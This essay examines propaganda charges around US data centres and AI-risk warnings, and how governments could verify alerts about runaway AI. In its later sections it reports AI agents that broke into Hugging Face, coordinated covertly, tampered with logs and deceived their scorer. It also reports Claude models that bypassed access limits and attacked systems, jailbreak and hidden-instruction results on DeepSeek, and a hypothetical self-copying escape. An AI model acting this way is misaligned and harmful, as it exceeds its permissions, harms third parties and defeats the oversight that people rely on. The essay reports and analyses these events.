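Alethea, an American company that sells online threat monitoring, reported about 700 mentions of data centres in Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media between January and June 2026 (*All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone*, 2026). That is about four a day, which is not many for the state media of three countries.

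Each country's outlets fitted the subject to their usual themes. RT presented American communities as fighting a technology industry that was about to collapse. *China Daily* ran the headline "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing", and about 46 Chinese articles contrasted China's success in building computing capacity with American failure. Iranian outlets blamed data centres for pollution and linked them to Israel.

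Alethea found some invented stories, but they were about Armenia. Alethea's *How State Actors and AI Slop Are Amplifying Data Center Revolt*, a longer account of the same research, describes two false stories about a data centre being built at Hrazdan with chips from the American company Nvidia. The first, on a website imitating the technology site TechCrunch, said that Hrazdan faced a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days. The second imitated Gizmodo, a similar site, and used a real journalist's name to say that the local power supply could not support the project. Alethea attributes both stories to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. A recent false story about Armenia had involved a smuggled virus and an American military attaché, so the operators may have cared less about AI than about Armenia's move towards the West.

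Alethea's study also covers Facebook pages with names such as "Life in Oklahoma", whose owners are in Bangladesh and post AI-generated pictures attacking data centres. The pages are poor evidence of state propaganda. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti Data Center Slop With AI* found hundreds of similar pages and treats them as spam that follows whatever Americans are angry about. Graphika, another company that analyses social media, also thought some of the pages might exist only to make money. In *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, its analyst Dina Sadek said that Graphika had "not yet seen evidence of organized or scaled influence operations" by a foreign actor. She mentioned two exceptions, the Facebook pages and a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. She said Americans were leading the online opposition.

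Alethea warns that such content could lead to "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition" if nobody stops it. But when Richards asked about the content's effects, the company replied that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact" (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

### How much of it was false?

The clearest falsehoods in these campaigns were the stories about Hrazdan and, if OpenAI is right, the claims about stolen ChatGPT data. Neither was about data centres in the United States.

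Other messages misrepresented something real. RT's social media channels spread clips in which Tucker Carlson said that data centres would leave towns with "no power left for residents". This exaggerates a strain on the grid into a total loss of power. Alethea says one of the Chinese comic strips was made to look like the work of a Maryland news outlet. If so, the strip misled readers about who had published it, even if it reported the auction prices correctly.

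The largest group consisted of accurate reports that foreign outlets or fake accounts repeated for their own purposes. Richards traced much of Alethea's evidence to American and other Western sources. Pro-Russian accounts had reposted heat-camera footage first shown by the American broadcaster PBS. Chinese articles about electricity bills followed reporting by Reuters and the New York Times, and those about delays in American construction drew on the Wall Street Journal. Alethea did not dispute this, and told Richards that foreign actors often do not invent falsehoods, probably because they have realised they don't need to.

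Some researchers call true information spread to cause harm *malinformation*, to distinguish it from disinformation. Richards argues that much of Alethea's material doesn't meet even that definition, if it also requires the information to be exaggerated or taken out of context. RT and *China Daily* also published most of the state media content openly, under their own names.

The posts about electricity bills that OpenAI found were covert: Chinese operators pretended to be American householders, which was deceptive even where the information was accurate. A reader who took the posts for complaints from hundreds of neighbours would have overestimated how many people were angry. But whether data centres raise a town's bills does not depend on who posts about it, and the reader could still have checked that claim in the linked news story.

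Rybar, a pro-Kremlin channel on the messaging service Telegram, dismissed OpenAI's report and said that American resistance to data centres was "organic". The polls and Graphika's findings largely support that claim, though Rybar had an obvious motive for making it because it was promoting opposition to data centres.

### Power bills and loss of control

The campaigns that OpenAI and X found were about electricity prices, tariffs and the security of personal data. The material Alethea describes also covers water, pollution and the supposed military use of data centres. None of it warned that an AI system might escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The closest was another Carlson clip that RT's channels spread, which claimed that data centres were meant for "micromanaging population", a fear about people using AI to control other people. But Alethea was looking for content about data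 centres, so its study can't show whether Russian state media warn of catastrophic risks elsewhere.

Electricity bills may suit these campaigns better because the grievance already existed and affected particular towns. A Chinese warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, unlike a complaint about bills, would also apply to China's own models. That might deter a government that has made AI a national priority, but RT's programmes on 5G show that a state can call a technology deadly abroad while promoting it at home.

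### Chinese coverage of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Chinese state media had a real case of AI escaping control to report. During a security test, OpenAI's *agents*, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Leading American models refused to process data from the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to study it.

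People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, published a Japanese-language report titled *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* ("Unprecedented runaway AI accident! Chinese-made AI helps resolve the situation", 2026). The report opened with the film *The Terminator*, in which machines attack humanity, then mostly retold the two American companies' accounts. It ended with a comment, attributed to American internet users, that OpenAI should learn from the openness of Chinese models.

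The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, focused more on trade policy than on danger. Its article *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who said the case exposed flaws in America's closed approach to AI and showed the value of cooperation. The article also criticised American plans to restrict Chinese models.

These reports overstated what the Chinese model did. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) notes that, according to Hugging Face's timeline, its security staff had already contained the break-in when they used GLM-5.2 to analyse it. The exaggeration also appeared outside Chinese media. Reuters, as summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), wrote that Hugging Face had used the model to "rein in"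 the agent, and the *Global Times* cited that report.

Other coverage was more neutral. Chen (2026), in *科普一下*, a video on the website of the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, asked experts whether AI might one day become conscious and rebel. Another report from that newspaper, in late August, covered how defenders could limit the harm when agents work together. Wu (2026), in *调查：OpenAI约700个智能体入侵"抱抱脸"* for the state news agency Xinhua, reported that independent American investigators had found that about 700 agents had taken part. Wu listed the precautions OpenAI had since taken, and did not mention the Chinese model or criticise American policy.

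*Who's watching the machines?* (2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, came closest of these reports to warning of catastrophe. It called the break-in a "chilling first" and warned that it might be too late to respond effectively once a large uncontrolled incident had begun. It also praised China the most, saying that Chinese technology had "ultimately neutralized" the incident. Its other examples of AI without enough rules were an American military strike in Venezuela, the European Union's exemption for military AI, and drones in the war in Ukraine. It did not mention the Chinese military's use of AI.

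These few items concern a single incident, so they can't show how Chinese state media treat catastrophic AI risk in general. In this case, the hazard was real and some outlets exploited it, much as the Reagan administration exploited the true charge about Sverdlovsk. Those outlets used it to argue for Chinese models and against American restrictions, but did not use it to demand that the United States stop developing AI.

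*Beijing Review* called for shared global rules and for the whole industry to put security first, but it proposed no specific rule that China would have to follow. Such a rule would have made its warning more credible.

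## Are sincere warnings about AI being dismissed as propaganda?

The fake accounts that criticised American data centres reached few people, but the idea of a foreign campaign has been useful to people who want to build the centres. In 2026 investors, members of Congress and cabinet officials said China was behind some or much of the opposition. Most of that opposition is about electricity, water and land. Less often, people have made the same charge against those who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe.

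### The "cells" in Utah

In April 2026 the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary announced a 40,000-acre data-centre campus, about the size of Washington, D.C., in Box Elder County, Utah. Hundreds of people protested when the county approved it in early May. On 11 May O'Leary told a Fox Business programme that his researchers had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He named the non-profit Alliance for a Better Utah and the political consultancy Elevate Strategies, and called them "proxies for the Chinese government".

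According to the blogger Andy Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, O'Leary's evidence consisted of internet addresses behind a burst of misinformation, and tax filings that supposedly tied the Alliance to Chinese money through Arabella, an American firm that manages progressive funds. The Alliance says O'Leary had spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that the Alliance's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in other years of the past decade.

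On 25 June, after the two groups sent a legal demand, O'Leary wrote that he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded them or the people he had named. Fox apologised. The groups and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox for defamation on 15 July. In their complaint, Alliance for a Better Utah (2026) and the other plaintiffs allege that O'Leary repeated the accusation in at least ten media appearances, said he had "proven it", and held up a chart that did not mention China. KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News* reports that both defendants plan to fight the suit.

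O'Leary still stood by the charge in early June, when he agreed to shrink the project by three-quarters after demands from local activists, the governor and the president of the state senate.

### The letters from Congress

On 4 June 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues wrote to the FBI director and two presidential advisers. They cited "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI and asked for a briefing by 18 June (Gizmodo, *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*, 2026). Guthrie said in a statement that Americans deserved to know who was paying for "the disinformation campaign" against new infrastructure (The Washington Times, 2026).

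The letter came six days before OpenAI's report on fake Chinese accounts, so Guthrie could not have relied on those findings. He relied mainly on two advocacy groups. One, Power the Future, campaigns against environmental groups, and its report was about billionaire donors, not China. The other, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, published *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), which describes influence through Chinese and Russian state media, foreign billionaires, and a network of American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham.

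The strongest part of the case is the network of Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. It moved about $278 million into six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023. The *New York Times* found in 2023 that its groups coordinated their work and closely followed Chinese government positions. Some of the groups have criticised American data centres and the limits on selling advanced chips to China. By July 2026 a federal grand jury was investigating Singham.

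In a second report, published on 29 June, the institute examined 21 local campaigns in which the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL) had taken part. The PSL is a small American party whose leaders also run several of Singham's non-profits. According to WDEZ, a Wisconsin radio station, the institute attributed ten temporary bans on data centres, one permanent ban and four cancelled or rejected projects to these campaigns.

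Masley accepts one of these cases. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the PSL led the opposition, trained residents to knock on doors and ran a petition that drew 20,000 signatures. The county executive then paused permits for data centres. But in DeForest, Wisconsin, a residents' group led the campaign and the PSL only helped. In Tucson, the institute counted a project as delayed although its developers had moved it outside the city and were going ahead.

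None of this shows that Beijing directed the campaigns. The second report does not show that Singham funds the PSL, which was founded in 2004, well before he began funding his network. The first report says that Indian authorities "judicially identified" the Chinese government as the source of payments to a related news outlet, but the document it cites is a police charge sheet, which is an accusation, not a court's finding.

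The evidence about billionaires is weaker. The institute says that foreign donors gave more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, and that a "significant portion" now goes to opponents of data centres. Masley found that these donors were European and that the total covers about a decade of giving to hundreds of groups, mostly before data centres became an issue. He found even loose ties to Singham's network in only two of the 231 organisations that signed a December 2025 letter calling for a national halt to construction.

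The institute also has an interest in the outcome. It campaigns for more American computing infrastructure, and the report's author used to work for a company that builds it. This is a reason to check the report's figures, but it doesn't make them wrong. Masley's conclusion is harder to explain by his interests, because he regards the fear of data centres as a "panic" and still thinks Americans started it.

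Richards objects more generally that reports grouping invented stories with reposted American journalism encourage readers to doubt that the opposition is real, even if each finding is accurate. Once opponents are supposedly linked to a foreign power, officials can dismiss them without answering them. Guthrie's statement had this effect because it referred to a single "disinformation campaign" when many of the complaints about bills and water came from local residents.

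Others distinguished foreign influence from Americans' own concerns. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence, but also wrote that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs. FDD proposed sanctions on Chinese contractors that run fake accounts and on the officials who hire them, which would punish the deception without penalizing American critics. Masley also supports investigating Singham's network.

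### Could fake accounts have changed public opinion?

American opinion of data centres has worsened quickly, as several polls show:

- The news site Heatmap asked registered voters about a data centre near them. They were evenly split in August 2025, but by May 2026 only 21 per cent were in favour and 71 per cent were opposed.
- In March 2026 Gallup found 71 per cent opposed to a data centre in their own area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. Fortune (2026) reports that opposition was 75 per cent among Democrats and about 63 per cent among Republicans.
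- In the University of Pennsylvania's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 49 per cent in February and March 2026 to 61 per cent in early August.
- In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, support for building new ones fell from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in April 2026, according to a *Washington Post* poll.
- In August 2026 YouGov asked whether new data centres were good or bad for the country. Walker reports that 24 per cent said good and 47 per cent said bad.

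Only results from the same pollster can safely be compared. Gallup and the University of Pennsylvania asked about local data centres at nearly the same time, yet their figures differ by 22 percentage points, probably because they worded the question or the answer options differently. Comparing the Pennsylvania figure for March with Heatmap's for May would show a jump that may never have happened.

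The Pennsylvania series rose by 12 points in about five months, or more than 30 million adults. X identified about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting about AI and energy. If those accounts alone had caused the rise, each would have had to persuade about 160,000 people. Most of the posts that OpenAI examined received little or no response. A few accounts can sometimes start a story that others spread, but these accounts mostly repeated stories that American newspapers had already published.

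Masley points out that local opposition had already blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by mid-2025, when Singham's outlets began to write about data centres. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that his team had not "found much". He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought China had no need to make them.

The polls could also reflect ordinary opposition to local development. In YouGov's survey, only 33 per cent of Republicans thought data centres were bad for the country, about half the share who opposed having one nearby in Gallup's. People often accept a type of building in principle but oppose it near their homes. About 30 per cent of proposed solar and wind projects fail, partly because of local opposition.

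National polls show that small fake networks are a poor explanation for a change this large, though the polls can't rule out a foreign effect in one county.

### Warnings of catastrophe

So far the charge has concerned power, water and land. The clearest case of it being made against a warning of catastrophe followed a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. It was about the "existential threat" of AI, meaning the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) lists the four speakers: Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese academics joining by video, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan.

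Responsible Statecraft reports that before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders for asking foreigners to advise Americans on AI rules. The Bitcoin Policy Institute later called the discussion "the culmination of an influence campaign". Its evidence was that both Chinese speakers often appear in state media, that Zeng had used one of Xi Jinping's slogans in an article, and that Xue advises China's cabinet and opposes American limits on chip exports. Sanders had also introduced a bill a month earlier to halt data-centre construction.

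These facts show that Xue and Zeng have ties to the Chinese government, but not that the government arranged the event or influenced Sanders. Masley notes that Sanders's bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable AI safeguards, including China, which is the opposite of what Xue wants. Both men are also obvious guests for such a discussion. Zeng served on a UN advisory body on AI, and Xue wrote a 2024 paper on extreme risks with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most prominent scientists.

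Xue's position is a good reason to treat his claims about Beijing's intentions with caution. It has little bearing on his warning that people could lose control of an advanced AI system, since Tegmark and Krueger gave the same warning and neither works for China.

After OpenAI and X exposed covert Chinese activity, a writer for AEI, a conservative think tank, argued that it made Sanders's efforts look "even more reprehensible". But none of the exposed posts had warned of catastrophe. The letter from Senator Cotton's office also listed the discussion among its reasons for investigating foreign influence on data centres. Both used evidence about one dispute to cast suspicion on people in another.

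Some critics objected instead to the remedy Sanders proposed, cooperation with China. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board called his hopes for it a dangerous "fantasy", according to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. Someone could agree with the board that China would break any agreement and still take the danger seriously. In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders answered the complaint about his guests by saying that if President Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could meet too.

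An earlier charge concerned the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that was holding a conference on AI safety with a British government institute. On 21 November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Justice Department to ask about the centre, arguing that it should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited its conference, its comments on American policy and its staff's meetings with officials, but no instruction or payment from a government. Coulter, for Reuters, quotes the centre as saying it is "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities.

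Cruz's letter is partly about catastrophe but mostly about censorship, bias and inequality. The conference dealt with how dangerous a model must be before its maker should act. Cruz described talk of AI's dangers as "hyperbole" meant to gain control over information, which is a claim about motive. He also raised a legal question about registration, which would matter even if every warning from the centre were correct.

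In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that funds research on AI risk, had turned Americans against AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. The poll cannot show what caused this gap, because the two countries also differ in economic growth, press freedom and much else.

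Blaming China too freely may make the accusation less credible. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites Samm Sacks, a scholar of American and Chinese technology policy, who said that if everything counts as a Chinese threat to national security, nothing does. If officials later find a serious covert campaign, people who remember O'Leary's retraction may doubt them.

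### The American tests of DeepSeek

Governments and companies also accuse each other across borders. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, published tests of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents running on the DeepSeek model were about twelve times as likely as those running on American models to follow hostile instructions hidden in their work.

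Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American superiority and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". China's foreign ministry had already accused several countries of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology when they restricted DeepSeek that February.

That is an objection to the speaker, and Lutnick's statement gave it some support, because his department tested a foreign competitor of American companies and promoted those companies when it announced the results. But the political motive doesn't change how often the model obeyed malicious requests, and anyone who doubts the figure can download the model and repeat the test.

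Objections to the evidence are about what the tests could show. CAISI also scored how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which is fair to measure but is a different kind of problem from a security flaw. Weak safeguards don't prove sabotage, and CAISI did not show that DeepSeek had built them to harm Americans. A buyer can accept the security results, reject Lutnick's broader conclusion and put extra safeguards around the model.

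### Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers

In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state backed the hackers. It also said they had told Claude they were doing defensive security tests, and that the model had then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

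Chinese officials rejected the accusation, saying that China opposes hacking and that such charges need evidence. Their denial is almost no evidence of innocence, since a guilty government would be just as likely to issue one. But the request for evidence was reasonable, and Western specialists made it too. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that other defenders can use to look for the same attacker.

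Other specialists doubted that the hackers had got a model that often frustrated ordinary users to do so much on its own. Anthropic itself had written that Claude sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated what it had found. The company also corrected an early version of the report, which had greatly overstated how fast the model sent requests.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator alarmed by the report that its promoters wanted *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that would protect established companies, in this case by driving out freely available models. Anthropic does favour regulation, and it gains when people think its models are powerful. But it also had a reason to keep quiet, because publishing the report meant admitting that criminals had misused its product. Meta released free models, so it had a stake in the argument too. Critics raise similar suspicions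 about calls to pause AI development, which they say would help either the companies that are ahead or those that are behind.

The objections about evidence weaken some of Anthropic's claims more than others. Outsiders could not check the link to the Chinese state or the 80 to 90 per cent figure. The claim that somebody used Claude for hacking was easier to believe, because Anthropic could see the accounts and had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing crime. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 later showed that AI agents could carry out a serious attack, but it is not evidence of who was behind the one Anthropic reported.

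### What real devaluation would look like

A propaganda charge devalues a warning if people had good evidence for the warning, but the charge led them to believe or support it less because of who gave it. People who lose confidence because they find a flaw in the evidence are right to change their minds.

None of these cases meets that test. In Utah, O'Leary's opponents won a smaller project, and national opposition to local data centres grew while officials were blaming China. People doubted Anthropic's report largely because evidence was missing, and the House Homeland Security Committee still asked the company's chief executive to testify. People have kept using DeepSeek's models, but they may have believed the warning and accepted the risk because the models are free to download.

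The attack on Sanders's discussion comes closest to a sincere warning being dismissed as propaganda, because his critics used the Chinese speakers' ties to discredit a warning that American and Canadian researchers shared. But nobody measured whether the attack changed any minds. Responsible Statecraft described growing concern about existential risk on both the left and the right, and in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders welcomed plans by Washington and Beijing to hold their own talks on the dangers. Support for the warning might have grown faster without the attack, but we can't tell from these events.

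An experiment could test whether calling a sincere warning about AI propaganda makes people believe it less. Researchers could show three groups the same warning with the same evidence. The first group would be told nothing more, the second that two of the speakers advise the Chinese government, and the third that the warning was part of a Chinese influence campaign. If the third group believed the warning less than the second, the difference would come from the accusation of propaganda and not from the speakers' actual ties.

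## How far does the comparison between weapons charges and AI warnings hold?

AI companies keep their newest models where outsiders can't examine them, much as armies do with their germ collections. The models' abilities can also be used for good or harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, current models have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and whoever finds a flaw can fix it or use it to break in. The most serious dangers are hard to demonstrate before they cause harm, because a test shows only what a model did during that test.

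Rivalry also affects how governments receive AI warnings. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Later that month, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators had already attributed the American call for talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. They judged the call by the motive they saw behind it, as governments often do with weapons charges.

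International inspectors have no right to enter an AI company's data centres. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangement Bessent proposed has no way to be enforced or verified. She treats it as a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step by which rivals share more information to avoid accidents. Inspections are even further off for AI than for germ weapons, because no worldwide treaty bans states from building particular models.

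### Developers that report their own failures

The Soviet Union and then Russia hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk leak for thirteen years, whereas AI companies have sometimes reported their own failures within months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes several unintended actions by its Claude models. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

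Such an admission is good evidence that the events took place, with a high likelihood ratio, because a company whose models had behaved well would have little reason to invent misconduct on government websites. The admission also had a downside, since it prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

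Critics suspect AI companies of raising alarms to look powerful or win favourable rules, but that motive fits the October report poorly. Exploiting a basic flaw and shortening a link are unimpressive, and Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. The suspicion is more plausible for an earlier disclosure, on 30 July, that some of Anthropic's most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. But that disclosure was also embarrassing, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

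Readers should trust the admission more than the reassurance that came with it. Anthropic gains if people believe the October cases did little damage, and outsiders can't easily check the claim because the company withheld the organisations' names and some details. It had a reasonable motive, since the details could have exposed weaknesses in the organisations' systems.

A sincere report can also be incomplete. Anthropic found the July cases by searching about 141,000 records of its security tests. SecurityWeek reports that this search missed a separate batch of records, which the company came across in August while gathering material for outside investigators. The batch contained a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of another Claude model broke into a third party's system. The company might not have found this case without the outside investigation.

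These reports came from companies, not governments, and nobody knows how many incidents other developers have kept to themselves, so a developer's silence is poor evidence that its models are safe. But when a company reports a failure, a foreign government can read the company's own account instead of relying on a rival's accusation.

### Investigators from outside

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in investigators from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's opening statement, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and found that the agents had coordinated the break-in over several days on an unauthorised message board. The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning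 and collaboration* that the agents had tried to deceive the system that scored their test, partly by tampering with its logs.

METR published its findings by the end of August, whereas the American government had kept quiet about its own investigators' doubts over yellow rain. But METR's investigation was much weaker than an inspection by people with a right of access. The investigators needed OpenAI's permission and concentrated on a single week in July, and OpenAI could redact their findings. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious, ideally through independent researchers.

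Another country may not trust an American investigator. It is somewhat encouraging that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported METR's findings in the Hugging Face case in a neutral tone, but those findings embarrassed an American company, so Beijing had no reason to resist them. When CAISI, the American government's AI testing office, tested DeepSeek's models, the US commerce secretary used the results to promote American companies, which gave China a reason to distrust the testers. That case is a better guide to what would happen if American investigators found fault with a Chinese developer. Investigators from both countries, or from a third, would be harder to dismiss.

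### Tests that others can repeat

Nobody outside the Soviet Union could test the anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Chinese and American scientists can each run CAISI's tests on DeepSeek's models and compare the results, even if neither group trusts the other's government.

Outsiders can repeat a test only on models whose *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal to OpenAI, and one of the Anthropic models in the July disclosure was an internal research model. American officials can check a claim about a Chinese model that anyone can download, but Chinese officials can't do the same for a model that OpenAI has never released.

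A company can publish part of the evidence instead. After one of its incidents, Anthropic released the full transcript of its model Claude Mythos 5's actions so that others could build on the analysis. The company also tested the model on a version of the transcript edited to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. It reported that the model still attacked, despite acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Outsiders can read the original transcript and judge whether Anthropic described it fairly, but they would have to run the edited version on the model to confirm that result.

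Even a perfect repetition of the test can show that a model tends to ignore instructions to stop, but not whether a particular copy did so in a given data centre on a given night. The operator may have retrained the model or connected it to tools that the testers lack.

### A warning that accuses nobody

Accusing a state of making germ weapons implies that it means to use them, or at least that it is breaking a treaty. Even the charge that the Sverdlovsk anthrax had leaked by accident implied this, because the Soviet Union could not admit the accident without drawing attention to what the laboratory was doing. A warning that people may lose control of an AI system need not accuse anyone of bad intentions. In spring 2026 three American researchers raised this risk in China before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes loss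 of control as a problem the two countries should work on together.

The hazard may also threaten both the sender and the receiver of a warning. The Carnegie Endowment points out that someone could misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. If a Chinese model were attacking banks around the world, an American warning about it would help China too.

But facing the same danger does not mean the two governments share an interest in every remedy. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, saying a slowdown would help China catch up, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). A Chinese official could likewise suspect that an American warning was meant to slow Chinese companies. As with nuclear winter, the warning would be more credible if the United States accepted the same restrictions itself.

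A government that had launched a cyberattack could deny intent by saying that an AI system had escaped its control. An innocent government would say the same, so that claim alone would do little to distinguish an accident from an attack. An offer of help would be better evidence, because an attacker would be reluctant to help the victim end the attack. A government that had lost control of a model could supply the addresses of the computers the model was using and the means of blocking it.

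In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation. The US or Chinese government could then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it.

### An alarm through the incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China confirmed the agreement the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which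 incidents to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A warning about the other side's model would be a harder case. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that a model in a Chinese data centre is acting beyond its operators' control, that it is copying itself to rented servers abroad, and that it has continued despite an instruction to stop.

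Suppose also that, before the message, Beijing put the chance of such an event at 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. It thinks Washington would send this message in 50 per cent of cases where it was true, since the Americans might not notice every escape, and in 5 per cent of cases where it was false, either by mistake or to make a Chinese company switch off a good model. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the message raises the chance to about 17 per cent. These numbers are invented to show how each piece of evidence would matter.

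Beijing should give the message more weight if it contains details that Chinese technicians can check without American help, such as server addresses, transfer times and digital fingerprints of the copied files. The details must describe activity that would be unusual in an ordinary data centre, because a dishonest sender could easily list real machines with innocent traffic. It would also help if a hosting company in a third country reported finding one of the copies on its own servers, provided that the company had not simply heard about it from Washington.

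Sending a warning privately is some evidence that it is sincere. A government that mainly wanted to embarrass its rival would hold a press conference, as Russia did over the Ukrainian laboratories. If Washington leaked its warning to a newspaper the same afternoon, Beijing would have reason to doubt its sincerity. Privacy is less reassuring if a false warning is meant to make a Chinese company stop work, because that deception could succeed without publicity.

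Some evidence would sound impressive but add little. Beijing could not check a statement that American agencies had "high confidence". Washington might supply a conversation in which the model wrote that it wanted to escape, but somebody could have asked it to write that, or forged the text. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can get out of control. That is a reason for Beijing to start with an estimate higher than 2 per cent, but it is not evidence about what happened in this data centre. The Chinese company's denial would also be weak evidence if the company had not yet checked.

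### A cheap first check

Beijing could begin by asking the data centre's network provider to compare the American list with its own traffic records. The records should come from equipment that the model can't reach, since the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs. Technicians could make the comparison in an hour or so without letting a foreigner into the building or revealing anything about the model.

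Suppose the records would match the list 90 per cent of the time if the warning were true, and 3 per cent of the time if it were false. A match would multiply the odds by 30 and raise the chance of a runaway model from 17 to about 86 per cent. If the records did not match, the chance would return to its starting level of about 2 per cent. The check would take so little effort that it would probably be worth making even if Beijing had very little trust in the sender.

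A match would show that unusual traffic had left the data centre, but not why. Thieves might be stealing the model, a researcher might be running an authorised test, or an intruder, perhaps even an American one, might have caused the traffic. Beijing could then cut the machines' outside connections while the company works out who or what started the transfers. This would disrupt the company more than reading records would, but much less than shutting down the data centre.

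If Beijing shut down the model as soon as each warning arrived, Washington could interrupt Chinese research whenever it liked and would be more tempted to send false warnings. Suppose Washington sent warnings in 25 per cent of cases with no real escape, up from 5 per cent. The likelihood ratio would drop to 2, and a message would raise the estimated chance of a real escape only to about 4 per cent. A quick check before any drastic step therefore also protects the value of later warnings. The exception is an emergency that cannot wait an hour, such as interference with nuclear command.

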